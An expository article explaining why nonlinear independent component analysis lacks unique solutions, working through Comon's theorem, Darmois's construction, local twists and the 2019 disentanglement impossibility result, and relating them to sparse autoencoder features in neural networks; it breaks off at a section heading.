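# Why nonlinear independent component analysis has no unique solution, and what this means for sparse features in neural networks

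## Identifiability, independent sources and linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden variables from observations that mix them together. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate the task with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on its distance from each person. The aim is to recover each voice from the recordings alone, without knowing the weights. Researchers also apply ICA to electrical recordings from the scalp, where every electrode picks up a mixture of several kinds of brain activity.

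Nobody observes the separate voices, so the main check on a proposed answer is whether it accounts for the recordings. If two descriptions fit the same data equally well, it is unclear in what sense one of them is the true set of features. This is now a practical problem for researchers who break a neural network's internal activity down into "features" and want to know whether another breakdown would have done just as well. For linear mixtures of independent variables, statisticians have a precise answer, which depends on how many of the hidden variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

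### What identifiability means

A *source* is a hidden variable that is assumed to have helped generate the data; many papers call it a latent variable. The *mixing function* f is unknown and maps the sources s = (s₁, …, sₙ) to the observations x, so x = f(s). In the linear case, f multiplies the sources by a matrix A, so x = As. An *unmixing function* maps observations to estimated sources.

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if two different settings never produce the same distribution of data, that is, if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

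Their first example is a coin, modeled with one parameter, the probability λ of heads. In the limit of infinitely many tosses, the share of heads equals λ, so the model is identifiable. A second model replaces the coin with a computer program that draws a number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever z is zero or more. The probability of heads now depends only on the ratio μ/σ. The settings μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 5, σ = 5 both give heads about 84% of the time, as do infinitely many other pairs. Neither more tosses nor a better algorithm could distinguish these pairs, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method.

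The second model becomes identifiable if we fix σ at 1, because the tosses then determine μ. But the tosses give no evidence that σ is 1. If the data arose in the way an identifiable model assumes, a perfect fit recovers what generated them. The answer is "true" only in this conditional sense, because identifiability doesn't show that the model's assumptions hold.

For sources the strict definition asks too much. Double s₁ and halve the first column of A, and x stays the same. Swap two sources together with their columns, and again x stays the same. In symbols, for any permutation matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix Λ,

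As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s).

These are *harmless ambiguities*, because each estimated source still corresponds to exactly one true source. A recovered voice may be louder, have its sign flipped, or come second instead of first. In the nonlinear case, the harmless changes are reordering the sources and applying an invertible transformation to each one separately. From here on, a model is identifiable if any two settings that give the same data distribution differ only by harmless changes. Blending two voices is not harmless, and the theory of ICA is largely about when such blends can't be distinguished from the true sources.

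### Why Gaussian sources can rotate freely

The basic linear model has as many observed variables as sources, an invertible matrix A and no noise. The sources are mutually independent, which means the values of some give no information about the others. Since scale is a harmless ambiguity, we can set every source's mean to 0 and variance to 1.

Correlations alone only partly determine A. The covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ, which has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries, while A has n² unknowns. The difference, n(n−1)/2, is the number of angles that specify a rotation in n dimensions. A standard first step, *whitening*, transforms x linearly so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) shows that the remaining unknown is then an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation, possibly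 with a reflection. Principal component analysis cannot determine this matrix because it uses only correlations. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis that looks for independence beyond the absence of correlation.

With Gaussian sources there is nothing beyond correlation to look for. The joint density of n independent standard Gaussian sources is

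p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖s‖²).

Let x = Us, where U is orthogonal. Then s = Uᵀx, the determinant of U is ±1, and the density of the observations is

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²).

The last step holds because a rotation preserves lengths. The formula no longer contains U, so no amount of data on x can reveal U. The components of x are also independent standard Gaussians, so they satisfy every condition that the true sources satisfy. In factor analysis, the classical method from which ICA grew, this problem is called "factor rotation". Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that the exception is genuine and does not come from a weakness in the proofs.

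### Comon's theorem

ICA was in use before anyone could explain why it worked. Pavan and Miranda recount that Ans, Hérault and Jutten separated mixed signals in 1985, when researchers knew little about the limits of such techniques. Comon supplied the theory in the early 1990s.

His theorem concerns estimated sources y = Ms, where s is the vector of true sources and M is the product of the analyst's unmixing matrix and the true mixing matrix. Suppose that the true sources are mutually independent, none is constant, at most one is Gaussian, and M is invertible. If the components of y are pairwise independent, then M = ΛP for some invertible diagonal matrix Λ and permutation matrix P. An analyst who finds a linear unmixing with independent outputs has therefore recovered the true sources, up to order and scale.

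The proof rests on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Take independent variables u₁, …, u_N and form two weighted sums of them,

v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N.

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ that has a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant. Two sums that share a non-constant, non-Gaussian uᵢ are therefore dependent.

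The argument uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable u is the mean of exp(itu), considered as a function of t. It determines the whole distribution, and it turns sums of independent variables into products. Write ψ for its logarithm near t = 0. The independence of v₁ and v₂ then gives

ψ_v₁(t₁) + ψ_v₂(t₂) = Σᵢ ψ_uᵢ(aᵢt₁ + bᵢt₂).

The left side has no term that involves t₁ and t₂ jointly. On the right, every variable with both weights nonzero contributes such terms, and they have to cancel. A lemma shows that they can cancel only if the functions ψ_uᵢ for those variables are polynomials, and a theorem of Marcinkiewicz shows that a polynomial ψ belongs to a Gaussian variable or a constant. If two variables enter both sums in the same ratio, the proof first merges them into one, then uses Cramér's theorem that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if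 each of them is (counting constants as Gaussian).

To prove Comon's theorem, suppose that the components of y are pairwise independent but that M is not a rescaled permutation. Independent variables are uncorrelated, so after we scale all variances to 1, M is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix that is not a signed permutation has at least two columns with two or more nonzero entries. (If a column has a single nonzero entry, the rest of that entry's row must be zero. So if only one column had several nonzero entries, the other n − 1 columns would leave just one row for them.) Let the i-th column be one of these, with nonzero entries in rows j and k. Then y_j and y_k are independent and both contain sᵢ, so sᵢ is Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The second such column gives a second Gaussian source, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is Gaussian. A single Gaussian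 source does no harm because the components can stay independent after mixing only if at least two sources are Gaussian.

For smooth densities, *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a shorter, direct proof from the second derivatives of the log density, and Hyvärinen and colleagues present a similar one. If variables are independent, the log density is a sum of one function per variable, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal at every point. A rotation generally makes the matrix non-diagonal, unless its diagonal entries are all equal, in which case rotation leaves it unchanged. The log density of a standard Gaussian is a parabola, which has the same second derivative everywhere, so for Gaussian sources the diagonal entries are equal at every point. For other sources, there is a point where the diagonal entries all differ, and at that point only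 the original axes, up to order and sign, keep the matrix diagonal.

Non-Gaussianity is enough for a unique answer only when the sources are independent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) studies sources that satisfy a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, under which the average of one source does not depend on the value of another. Beyond being non-Gaussian, these sources must meet further conditions on their higher-order statistics for the answer to be unique.

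### Two sources turned by 45 degrees

A small case makes the difference visible. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources with the same symmetric distribution, mean 0 and variance 1, and turn them by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, y₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1 whatever the distribution of the sources, so correlations cannot be used to detect the rotation. If the sources are Gaussian, their joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), and y₁ and y₂ have the same joint density, so a scatter plot of the data is a round cloud both before and after the rotation.

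Now let each source be uniform between −√3 and √3. The pair (s₁, s₂) is then spread evenly over a square. After the turn, the square stands on its corner, and the data fill the region |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ √6. When y₁ is 0, y₂ can lie anywhere between about −2.45 and 2.45. When y₁ is close to 2.45, y₂ must be close to 0. The value of y₁ therefore gives information about y₂, so the two cannot be the independent sources.

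The Laplace distribution has the density (1/√2) exp(−√2|s|), with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It is a common model for sources that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The joint density of two such independent sources is ½ exp(−√2(|s₁| + |s₂|)). In the turned coordinates it becomes ½ exp(−2 max(|y₁|, |y₂|)), which does not split into a function of y₁ times a function of y₂, so y₁ and y₂ are dependent and the turn can again be detected from the data.

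Two numbers summarise the comparison. The first is excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the mean of its fourth power, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. The second is the mean of y₁²y₂², which would be 1 if y₁ and y₂ were independent.

| Sources | Excess kurtosis of each source | Excess kurtosis after the turn | Mean of y₁²y₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 1 |
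| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The 45-degree turn halves the kurtosis of the non-Gaussian sources. This is in line with the central limit theorem, since sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than their parts. A turn by an angle α multiplies the kurtosis by cos⁴α + sin⁴α, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where each output is one source up to sign. So an analyst can look for the sources by whitening the data and then rotating them until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.

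Forré shows that this recipe can fail even when Comon's theorem applies, because the theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, which is a weaker condition than nonzero excess kurtosis. For example, a source that equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise 0 has an excess kurtosis of exactly 0, so a search by kurtosis cannot find it. The mean of y₁²y₂² is also 1, as it would be if y₁ and y₂ were independent. But they are dependent, because y₂ is always 0 when y₁ equals √6 and is 0 only half of the time overall.

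### From sources to features in neural networks

A layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers for each input, called its *activation vector*. A single entry often has no obvious meaning, but directions in the space of these vectors sometimes do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the interest in such directions to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in a language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. This regularity is inconsistent, since GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in some tests but under 30% in a larger one.

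A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations are said to encode, such as the gender of a noun or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. How the analyst describes a feature can affect whether it matches a direction in the network. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from the activation vector along a direction. According to Lee and colleagues, probes that sorted the pieces into black and white were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes that sorted them into the current player's pieces and the opponent's reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but only the second matched directions in the network.

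The *linear representation hypothesis*, which Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In the form that matters for uniqueness, every activation vector a is a weighted sum of fixed directions,

a = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s_m d_m,

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and sᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. The set of directions is a *dictionary*, and it usually has more members than the activation vector has entries. The equation has the same form as x = As, with the features as sources and the dictionary as the mixing matrix. Smith (2024) separated a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Lee and colleagues list published counterexamples to the strong version, among them days of the week that lie on a circle. A claim that the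 dictionary is the one correct account of a network needs something close to the strong version, since a feature that is not a direction has no place of its own in the sum.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such a dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector and computes one coefficient for each of many candidate directions. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the directions with those coefficients to rebuild the vector. In a common version, training adjusts both halves to minimise

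‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|,

where D holds the directions, z the coefficients, and λ sets the price of using them. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second pushes most coefficients to zero for any given input. Huben and colleagues (2024) found interpretable directions in this way in the small language model Pythia-70M, including one for words that begin with "w". Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they turned it up, the model's output drifted towards the bridge. That experiment is good evidence that the direction affects what the model does. It leaves open whether a different dictionary would have supplied equally effective directions.

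Accurate reconstruction cannot settle this, for the same reason that correlations cannot settle the rotation in ICA. For any invertible matrix R, replacing D with DR⁻¹ and z with Rz leaves the reconstructed vector unchanged. Interpretability researchers hope that sparsity will resolve this ambiguity, as non-Gaussianity does in the linear theory. The two properties are closely related, because a variable that is nearly always zero is among the most strongly non-Gaussian found in ordinary applications. For example, if a feature is absent from 90% of inputs and its strength when present follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, its overall distribution has an excess kurtosis of 27, nine times that of the Laplace distribution.

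The sparsity penalty also distinguishes the original directions from rotated ones. Suppose two such features are independent and have perpendicular directions of length 1. The true dictionary uses 0.2 nonzero coefficients per input on average. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees rebuilds every vector just as well, but both its coefficients are nonzero whenever either feature is present, so the average rises to 0.38. An input that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, has a penalty of 1 in the true dictionary and √2 ≈ 1.41 in the rotated one. For an input that contains both features at strength 1, the penalties are 2 and 1.41. Inputs with one feature are 18 times as common as inputs with both in this example, so the true dictionary has the lower average penalty. If the two features nearly always appeared together at similar strength, the rotated dictionary would have the lower average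 penalty.

Hyvärinen and colleagues note that ICA is similar to sparse coding and dictionary learning, the older methods on which SAEs build. In their view, the only real differences are that dictionary learning allows noise and has more components than observed variables. Even with more components than variables, a theorem of Kagan, Linnik and Rao, which Forré restates, fixes the directions of independent non-Gaussian sources up to order and scale. But SAE training does not require the features to be independent, and features of real text often occur together, so Comon's theorem does not apply directly, and a uniqueness guarantee for SAEs has to rely on sparsity instead. Guarantees based on independence and those based on sparsity both assume that the data are a linear function of the sources. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map, independent non-Gaussian sources can no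 longer be recovered uniquely.

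## How a nonlinear mixture gives infinitely many sets of independent components

For linear mixtures with at most one Gaussian source, Comon's theorem shows that finding an unmixing function with independent outputs is equivalent to recovering the true sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two tasks for nonlinear mixtures, where infinitely many unmixing functions give independent outputs, but each output is in general still a blend of several sources.

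Darmois found a way to build such solutions from the observations alone. Two other methods start from the true sources and replace them with different variables that have the same joint distribution.

### Darmois's construction

Take two observed variables that depend on each other, such as the height x₁ and the weight x₂ of adults. Keep x₁ and replace x₂ with

z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

where capital letters stand for the random variables and small letters for the observed values. For a given person, z₂ is the share of people of the same height who weigh no more than that person. At any height, a tenth of people fall in the lowest tenth for weight, another tenth in the next, and so on. So z₂ is uniform between 0 and 1 at every height, and a person's height gives no information about it.

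This works in general because, if a distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) is continuous and increasing, then P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u, so F(X) is uniform between 0 and 1. Darmois's construction applies this separately to the conditional distribution of x₂ at each value of x₁. Replacing x₂ with z₂ loses no information, because we can compute a person's weight from their height and z₂. If we also replace x₁ with z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), we have an invertible function of the data with two independent uniform outputs.

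Darmois published the construction in the early 1950s, at about the same time as the theorem on weighted sums that makes linear ICA work. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the consequence as absurd, because if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as an independent component. For example, we could have kept weight and replaced height. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that instead of keeping an observed variable, we can first compute some other quantity from x₁ and x₂, such as body mass index, and keep that.

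### Many variables and many solutions

Hyvärinen and Pajunen extended the construction to n variables in *Nonlinear independent component analysis: Existence and uniqueness results* (1999). Their method handles the variables one at a time, and *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which reviews the proof, compares it to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the procedure in linear algebra that makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Here each new output is independent of the earlier ones:

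zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | X₁ = x₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁ = xᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, n.

We can show that the outputs are independent by using the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, to compute their joint density. Since zᵢ does not depend on later observations, this matrix is triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These entries are the conditional densities p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), so the determinant equals the joint density p(x). Dividing p(x) by the determinant gives the density of z, which is 1 throughout the unit cube. The outputs are therefore independent and uniform.

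This argument holds however x arose. As Gresele and colleagues note, the outputs are independent even if the sources were not. Under the linear model, data can be evidence against independent sources, because for some data no linear unmixing gives independent outputs. The unrestricted nonlinear model fits any data with a positive density, so a perfect fit is no evidence that independent sources exist.

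Hyvärinen and Pajunen also showed that the solution is far from unique. One way to get another solution is to apply an invertible linear transformation to x before starting the construction. Another is to use *measure-preserving maps*, which are invertible changes of variables that leave a joint distribution unchanged. If g(x) is uniform on the cube and h is a measure-preserving map of the cube, then h(g(x)) is also uniform on the cube, so its components are independent.

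This second method gives every solution, once we rescale each output to be uniform. If g and g′ both turn the data into independent uniform variables, then the map that takes g(x) to g′(x) must preserve the uniform distribution. The solutions are therefore exactly what we get by applying measure-preserving maps of the cube to the outputs of g. A few of these maps only reorder or flip the outputs, which is harmless, but the rest mix them.

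The result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that time series can provide more information, because independent sources must also be independent of each other's past values. Later work used this as one way around the result.

### A linear mixture with a nonlinear answer

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. The mixture is linear and neither source is Gaussian, so by Comon's theorem the only linear unmixing with independent outputs is s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₂ = x₂, up to order and scale.

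Now apply Darmois's construction to the same data, starting with x₁. Write t for the sum s₁ + s₂, and suppose first that t is at most 1. In the unit square of possible sources, the points with a smaller sum form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length t, so z₁ = t²/2. For a given sum, s₂ is uniform between 0 and t, so the share of cases with a smaller s₂ is s₂/t. Hence

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2, z₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

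If t is more than 1, the points with a *larger* sum form a triangle with two sides of length 2 − t in the opposite corner, so z₁ = 1 − (2 − t)²/2. Since s₁ cannot exceed 1, s₂ must be at least t − 1. It is then uniform between t − 1 and 1, an interval of length 2 − t. The part of the interval below s₂ has length s₂ − (t − 1) = 1 − s₁. Hence

z₁ = 1 − (2 − s₁ − s₂)²/2, z₂ = (1 − s₁)/(2 − s₁ − s₂).

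The two pairs of formulas agree where t = 1. The sources (0.2, 0.6) give the outputs (0.32, 0.75), and (0.8, 0.7) give (0.875, 0.4). If we raise s₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 and hold s₂ at 0.6, the outputs become about (0.41, 0.67). A change in one source alters both outputs, so neither output corresponds to a single source.

We can check directly that z₁ and z₂ are independent. When t is at most 1, the partial derivatives of z₁ with respect to s₁ and s₂ are both t, and those of z₂ are −s₂/t² and s₁/t². The determinant of the Jacobian is

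t · s₁/t² + t · s₂/t² = (s₁ + s₂)/t = 1.

The same calculation gives 1 in the other half. The map from s to z therefore preserves area and turns a square evenly filled with points into another evenly filled square. In the lower half, the diagonal lines on which s₁ + s₂ is constant become vertical, and the rays from the corner (0, 0) become horizontal.

The result depends on which variable we start with, and that choice is arbitrary. If we start with x₂, the first output is s₂. Given x₂, the other observation, x₁, is uniform between x₂ and x₂ + 1, so the second output is x₁ − x₂ = s₁, and the construction recovers the true sources. If we start with x₁ + cx₂, for any constant c other than −1, the first output is again a blend of s₁ and s₂. Each choice gives two independent uniform variables from which we can reconstruct the data exactly.

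This does not contradict Comon's theorem, which concerns linear unmixing, because z₁ and z₂ are not linear functions of x. The data and the sources are the same in both analyses, but the answer is no longer unique when the analyst also allows nonlinear functions such as these, so uniqueness depends on the allowed functions as well as on the data.

Nor can the data show that the linear restriction is right. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ had been the true sources, and that the observations had arisen from them through

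x₁ = √(2z₁), x₂ = z₂√(2z₁)

when z₁ is at most ½, and through the matching formulas in the other half. The distribution of x would be exactly the same. Linear ICA would still return s₁ and s₂, which would now be the wrong answer. Dictionary methods for neural networks impose a similar restriction, so if a dictionary is unique, it is unique among linear descriptions of the activations.

In this example, the map from s to z is continuous but has a crease along the line s₁ + s₂ = 1, which comes from the corners of the parallelogram that the data fill. Requiring the map to be smooth would not exclude all alternative sets of independent components, as the next two constructions show.

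### Turning sources into Gaussians and back

As the last section showed, linear ICA cannot recover independent Gaussian sources of equal variance, because they remain independent under any rotation. Nonlinear ICA has the same problem with any independent sources that have smooth, positive densities, because an analyst can convert them into Gaussians and then rotate them. In the procedure Gresele and colleagues describe below, Fᵢ is the distribution function of source i and Φ is that of a standard Gaussian.

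1. Replace each source sᵢ with Fᵢ(sᵢ), which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each result, which gives independent standard Gaussians.
3. Rotate these Gaussians with an orthogonal matrix R. They remain independent standard Gaussians.
4. Apply Φ and then Fᵢ⁻¹ to each component, which restores the original distributions.

The new variables s′ have the same joint distribution as s, but each generally depends on several of the original sources. If we call the whole map a, so that s′ = a(s), then the observations x = f(s) can also be written as x = f(a⁻¹(s′)). The mixing function f∘a⁻¹ with sources s′ therefore fits the data as well as f with sources s. Each new variable depends on a single original source only if R does no more than reorder the Gaussians and flip their signs.

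For two uniform sources and a rotation of 45 degrees, the point (0.2, 0.6) becomes (−0.84, 0.25) on the Gaussian scale. The rotation moves it to (−0.77, −0.42), and converting back to the uniform scale gives about (0.22, 0.34).

Unlike the 45-degree rotation in the linear case, this rotation doesn't change the distribution, because the last step bends the cloud of points back into the original square.

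### A local twist

Both constructions so far change almost every point. An alternative can also agree with the truth nearly everywhere and differ from it only inside a small disc. Let s₁ and s₂ again be uniform on the unit square, choose a point c in the square, and let ρ be at most the distance from c to the nearest edge. Describe each point near c by its distance r and direction θ from c, and send

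(r, θ) to (r, θ + α(r)),

where the angle α(r) falls smoothly to zero as r approaches ρ and stays at zero beyond it. Points inside the disc move around c by an amount that depends on their distance from it, and all other points stay where they are.

This map preserves area. A small patch of the plane has area r dr dθ in these coordinates. The map leaves r unchanged, and the Jacobian of the new coordinates with respect to the old ones is

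| | Change in r | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| New distance | 1 | 0 |
| New direction | α′(r) | 1 |

with determinant 1. We can also picture the disc as a set of thin concentric rings. Each ring turns as a rigid body, which does not alter its area, and neighbouring rings slide past one another. Because every patch keeps its area, points that fill the square evenly still do so after the twist. The twisted coordinates are therefore independent and uniform, like the originals.

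For example, c could be the centre of the square, with ρ = 0.5 and α(r) = 180° × (1 − 4r²)² inside the disc. Points close to the centre turn by almost 180 degrees. The point (0.2, 0.6) is about 0.32 from the centre and turns by about 65 degrees, to roughly (0.28, 0.27). Points in the corners of the square do not move. With this α, the map has continuous first derivatives, so it has no creases. Other choices of α make all higher derivatives continuous too.

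*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) gives the construction for any number of dimensions, replacing the disc with a ball and using a rotation matrix that varies with distance from the ball's centre. The authors credit the construction to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Labelled examples, each pairing an observation with its true sources, would not determine the interior of the square even if they covered every point close to its edge, because a twist in the interior would agree with all of them.

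Multiplying α(r) by a factor that grows gradually from zero gives a continuous path of solutions that starts at the true one. An algorithm that reached the true sources could therefore move away from them without fitting the data any worse. Since we can combine twists with different centres, radii and angles, a finite list of numbers cannot describe all the solutions, unlike in the linear Gaussian case, where the angles of a rotation are enough.

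### Why non-Gaussian sources do not help

Linear ICA relies on the sources being non-Gaussian, but for nonlinear mixtures even a stronger assumption, such as that every source follows a Laplace distribution, does not make the solution unique. An analyst can give an output any continuous distribution by applying an increasing function to it. If the output z has distribution function F and the desired one is G, then G⁻¹(F(z)) has the desired distribution. This changes each output separately, so independent outputs stay independent.

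The Darmois outputs from the example, (0.32, 0.75), become about (−0.32, 0.49) when converted to the Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Converting all the outputs this way gives two independent Laplace variables. Both would pass a test for non-Gaussianity, even though each is still a blend of s₁ and s₂.

Even knowing every source's distribution exactly is not enough to identify the sources, because mapping them to Gaussians, rotating them and mapping them back gives different independent components with exactly the same distributions. In the linear case, non-Gaussianity identifies the sources in combination with a strong restriction on the mixing function. Rotating non-Gaussian sources leaves detectable dependence between the components, which a linear unmixing cannot remove by bending the data.

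### The impossibility theorem of 2019

Machine learning researchers met the same problem in work on *disentanglement*, which aimed to train a network on unlabelled images so that each number in its internal representation would track one factor of variation, such as an object's position or colour. Most of the leading methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a few latent variables and a second rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards independent Gaussians. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that using Gaussians brings back even the classical problem of rotation.

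Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem about this non-uniqueness in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Let z be a vector of two or more independent variables with a density. Then there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere.

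The proof converts the variables into Gaussians, multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix and converts them back. The matrix must have no zero entries, so that every new variable depends on every old one. The proof uses A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1. An off-diagonal entry of A is −2vᵢvⱼ, which is nonzero if no component of v is zero, and a diagonal entry is 1 − 2vᵢ², which is nonzero if no component equals ±√½. Infinitely many vectors meet both conditions.

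Suppose some method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. A second model with the latent variables f(z) produces exactly the same images, and the representation is completely entangled with respect to those variables. A method that uses only the images cannot determine which model is the true one, so it must fail for at least one of them. The paper describes this result as perhaps unsurprising given Hyvärinen and Pajunen's work, and presents the explicit construction of completely entangled alternatives as its contribution. The theorem requires a density, so it does not directly cover variables that are exactly zero on most inputs.

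They tested how much this mattered in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of seven image data sets. The images showed simple shapes, cars, toys and coloured objects, and the true factors were known. All models had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. Six published scores measured how well each model disentangled the factors.

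The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good settings. All six scores require knowledge of the true factors. Quantities that a user could compute without that knowledge, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the better models.

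The authors also tested whether a setting that did well on one score and data set would do well on others. They chose the best setting for one score on one data set, trained a model with it using a new seed, and compared that model with a randomly chosen one. It did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials when the score and data set stayed the same, 59.3% when only the data set changed, and 54.9% when both changed, which is little better than chance.

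These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly. The theorem concerns arbitrary functions and unlimited data, whereas the experiment used one family of convolutional networks, so some of the variation between seeds may reflect training that stopped at a poor solution. The methods used regularisation to enforce independence. In most of them, stronger regularisation made randomly sampled latent values less correlated but their means more correlated, and users normally take the means as the representation. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), added that the scores do not always measure the same notion of disentanglement. The experiment is stronger evidence that, with these methods, a user without labels had no dependable way to recognise a good representation.

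Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility of disentanglement, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They asked researchers to state which assumptions or labels they relied on. Theorists had already begun to prove uniqueness using an observed auxiliary variable, and others restricted the mixing function.

### Almeida's objection

More than a decade earlier, Almeida had argued in *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* that the lack of a unique solution need not matter much in practice. If the mixture is not too strongly nonlinear, suitable *regularisation*, meaning a preference for some solutions over others during training, should recover approximately the right sources. The example with the two uniform sources gives this idea some support, because the Darmois solution bends the square severely, whereas the correct unmixing is linear. A preference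 for gentler functions would therefore select the correct unmixing.

Almeida tested the argument on a real mixture. He printed five pairs of images, each pair on opposite sides of a sheet of thin, semi-transparent "onion skin" paper, and scanned both sides. In each scan the image from the other side showed through, and the brightness at each point was a markedly nonlinear function of the two originals. He trained a small neural network to turn the two brightness values at each pixel into two outputs with as little *mutual information* as possible. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when the outputs are independent.

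Almeida regularised the network in three ways. It started as the identity map, so its outputs equalled its inputs. It had to treat the two sides of the paper symmetrically, and it stayed linear for the first 100 of its 400 rounds of training. Almeida compared the results with those of linear ICA, running each method ten times on every pair of images.

The table shows one of Almeida's four quality measures, the ratio of the true image's variance to the error's variance, in decibels. Higher values are better. He computed the ratio after applying the best increasing function to each output, so that harmless changes in the brightness scale do not count as errors. Each value is the average over the two images in a pair.

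| Images on the two sides | Unseparated | Linear ICA | Nonlinear ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars of different brightness | 12.1 and 12.2 | 17.8 and 17.6 | 20.6 and 20.2 |
| Natural scenes with fine detail | 8.7 and 12.3 | 13.1 and 16.3 | 16.0 and 18.3 |
| Natural scene and printed text | 15.4 and 15.4 | 19.3 and 19.7 | 20.6 and 20.9 |
| Printed text on both sides | 17.1 and 16.7 | 20.2 and 20.1 | 20.5 and 20.5 |
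| Natural scenes with large even areas | 16.7 and 10.9 | 19.7 and 19.0 | 20.3 and 18.9 |

Nonlinear separation was clearly better than linear ICA for the first three pairs. The bars improved by nearly 3 decibels, so the error variance fell by almost half. The gain was very small for two pages of text, because most pixels were white on at least one side and linear ICA already separated such pages well. In the last pair, the two images were not independent, and the nonlinear method made one slightly better and the other slightly worse. Almeida attributes this to the network's extra freedom, which allowed training to make the outputs more independent than the true images were.

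So approximate recovery from a real nonlinear mixture is possible, even though infinitely many other solutions exist. But the experiment doesn't establish when regularisation will work. Almeida called the nonlinearity "medium intensity", but didn't give a measure of how strong it can be before the method fails, or a bound on the error. He also reported that finding conditions that suited all five pairs took a good deal of experimentation. He could check each attempt against the original images, but an analyst who lacks the true sources can't tune a method this way.

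A small local twist is only slightly nonlinear, so a regulariser that favours nearly linear functions may not exclude it. This does little harm if approximate recovery is enough, because the twisted sources are close to the true ones. A guarantee of approximate recovery would require a proof that every solution the regulariser allows is close to the true sources, and Almeida gave no such proof.

The preference also has to match how the data arose. Almeida had physical grounds for it in his experiment, because each scan mostly showed the image on its own side and he had treated the two sides of the paper alike. In the example with two uniform sources, the same observations could have come from a linear mixture of s₁ and s₂ or a nonlinear mixture of z₁ and z₂. Regularisation towards linear functions would return s₁ and s₂ in both cases, which would be wrong in the second.

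## How an observed auxiliary variable restores uniqueness

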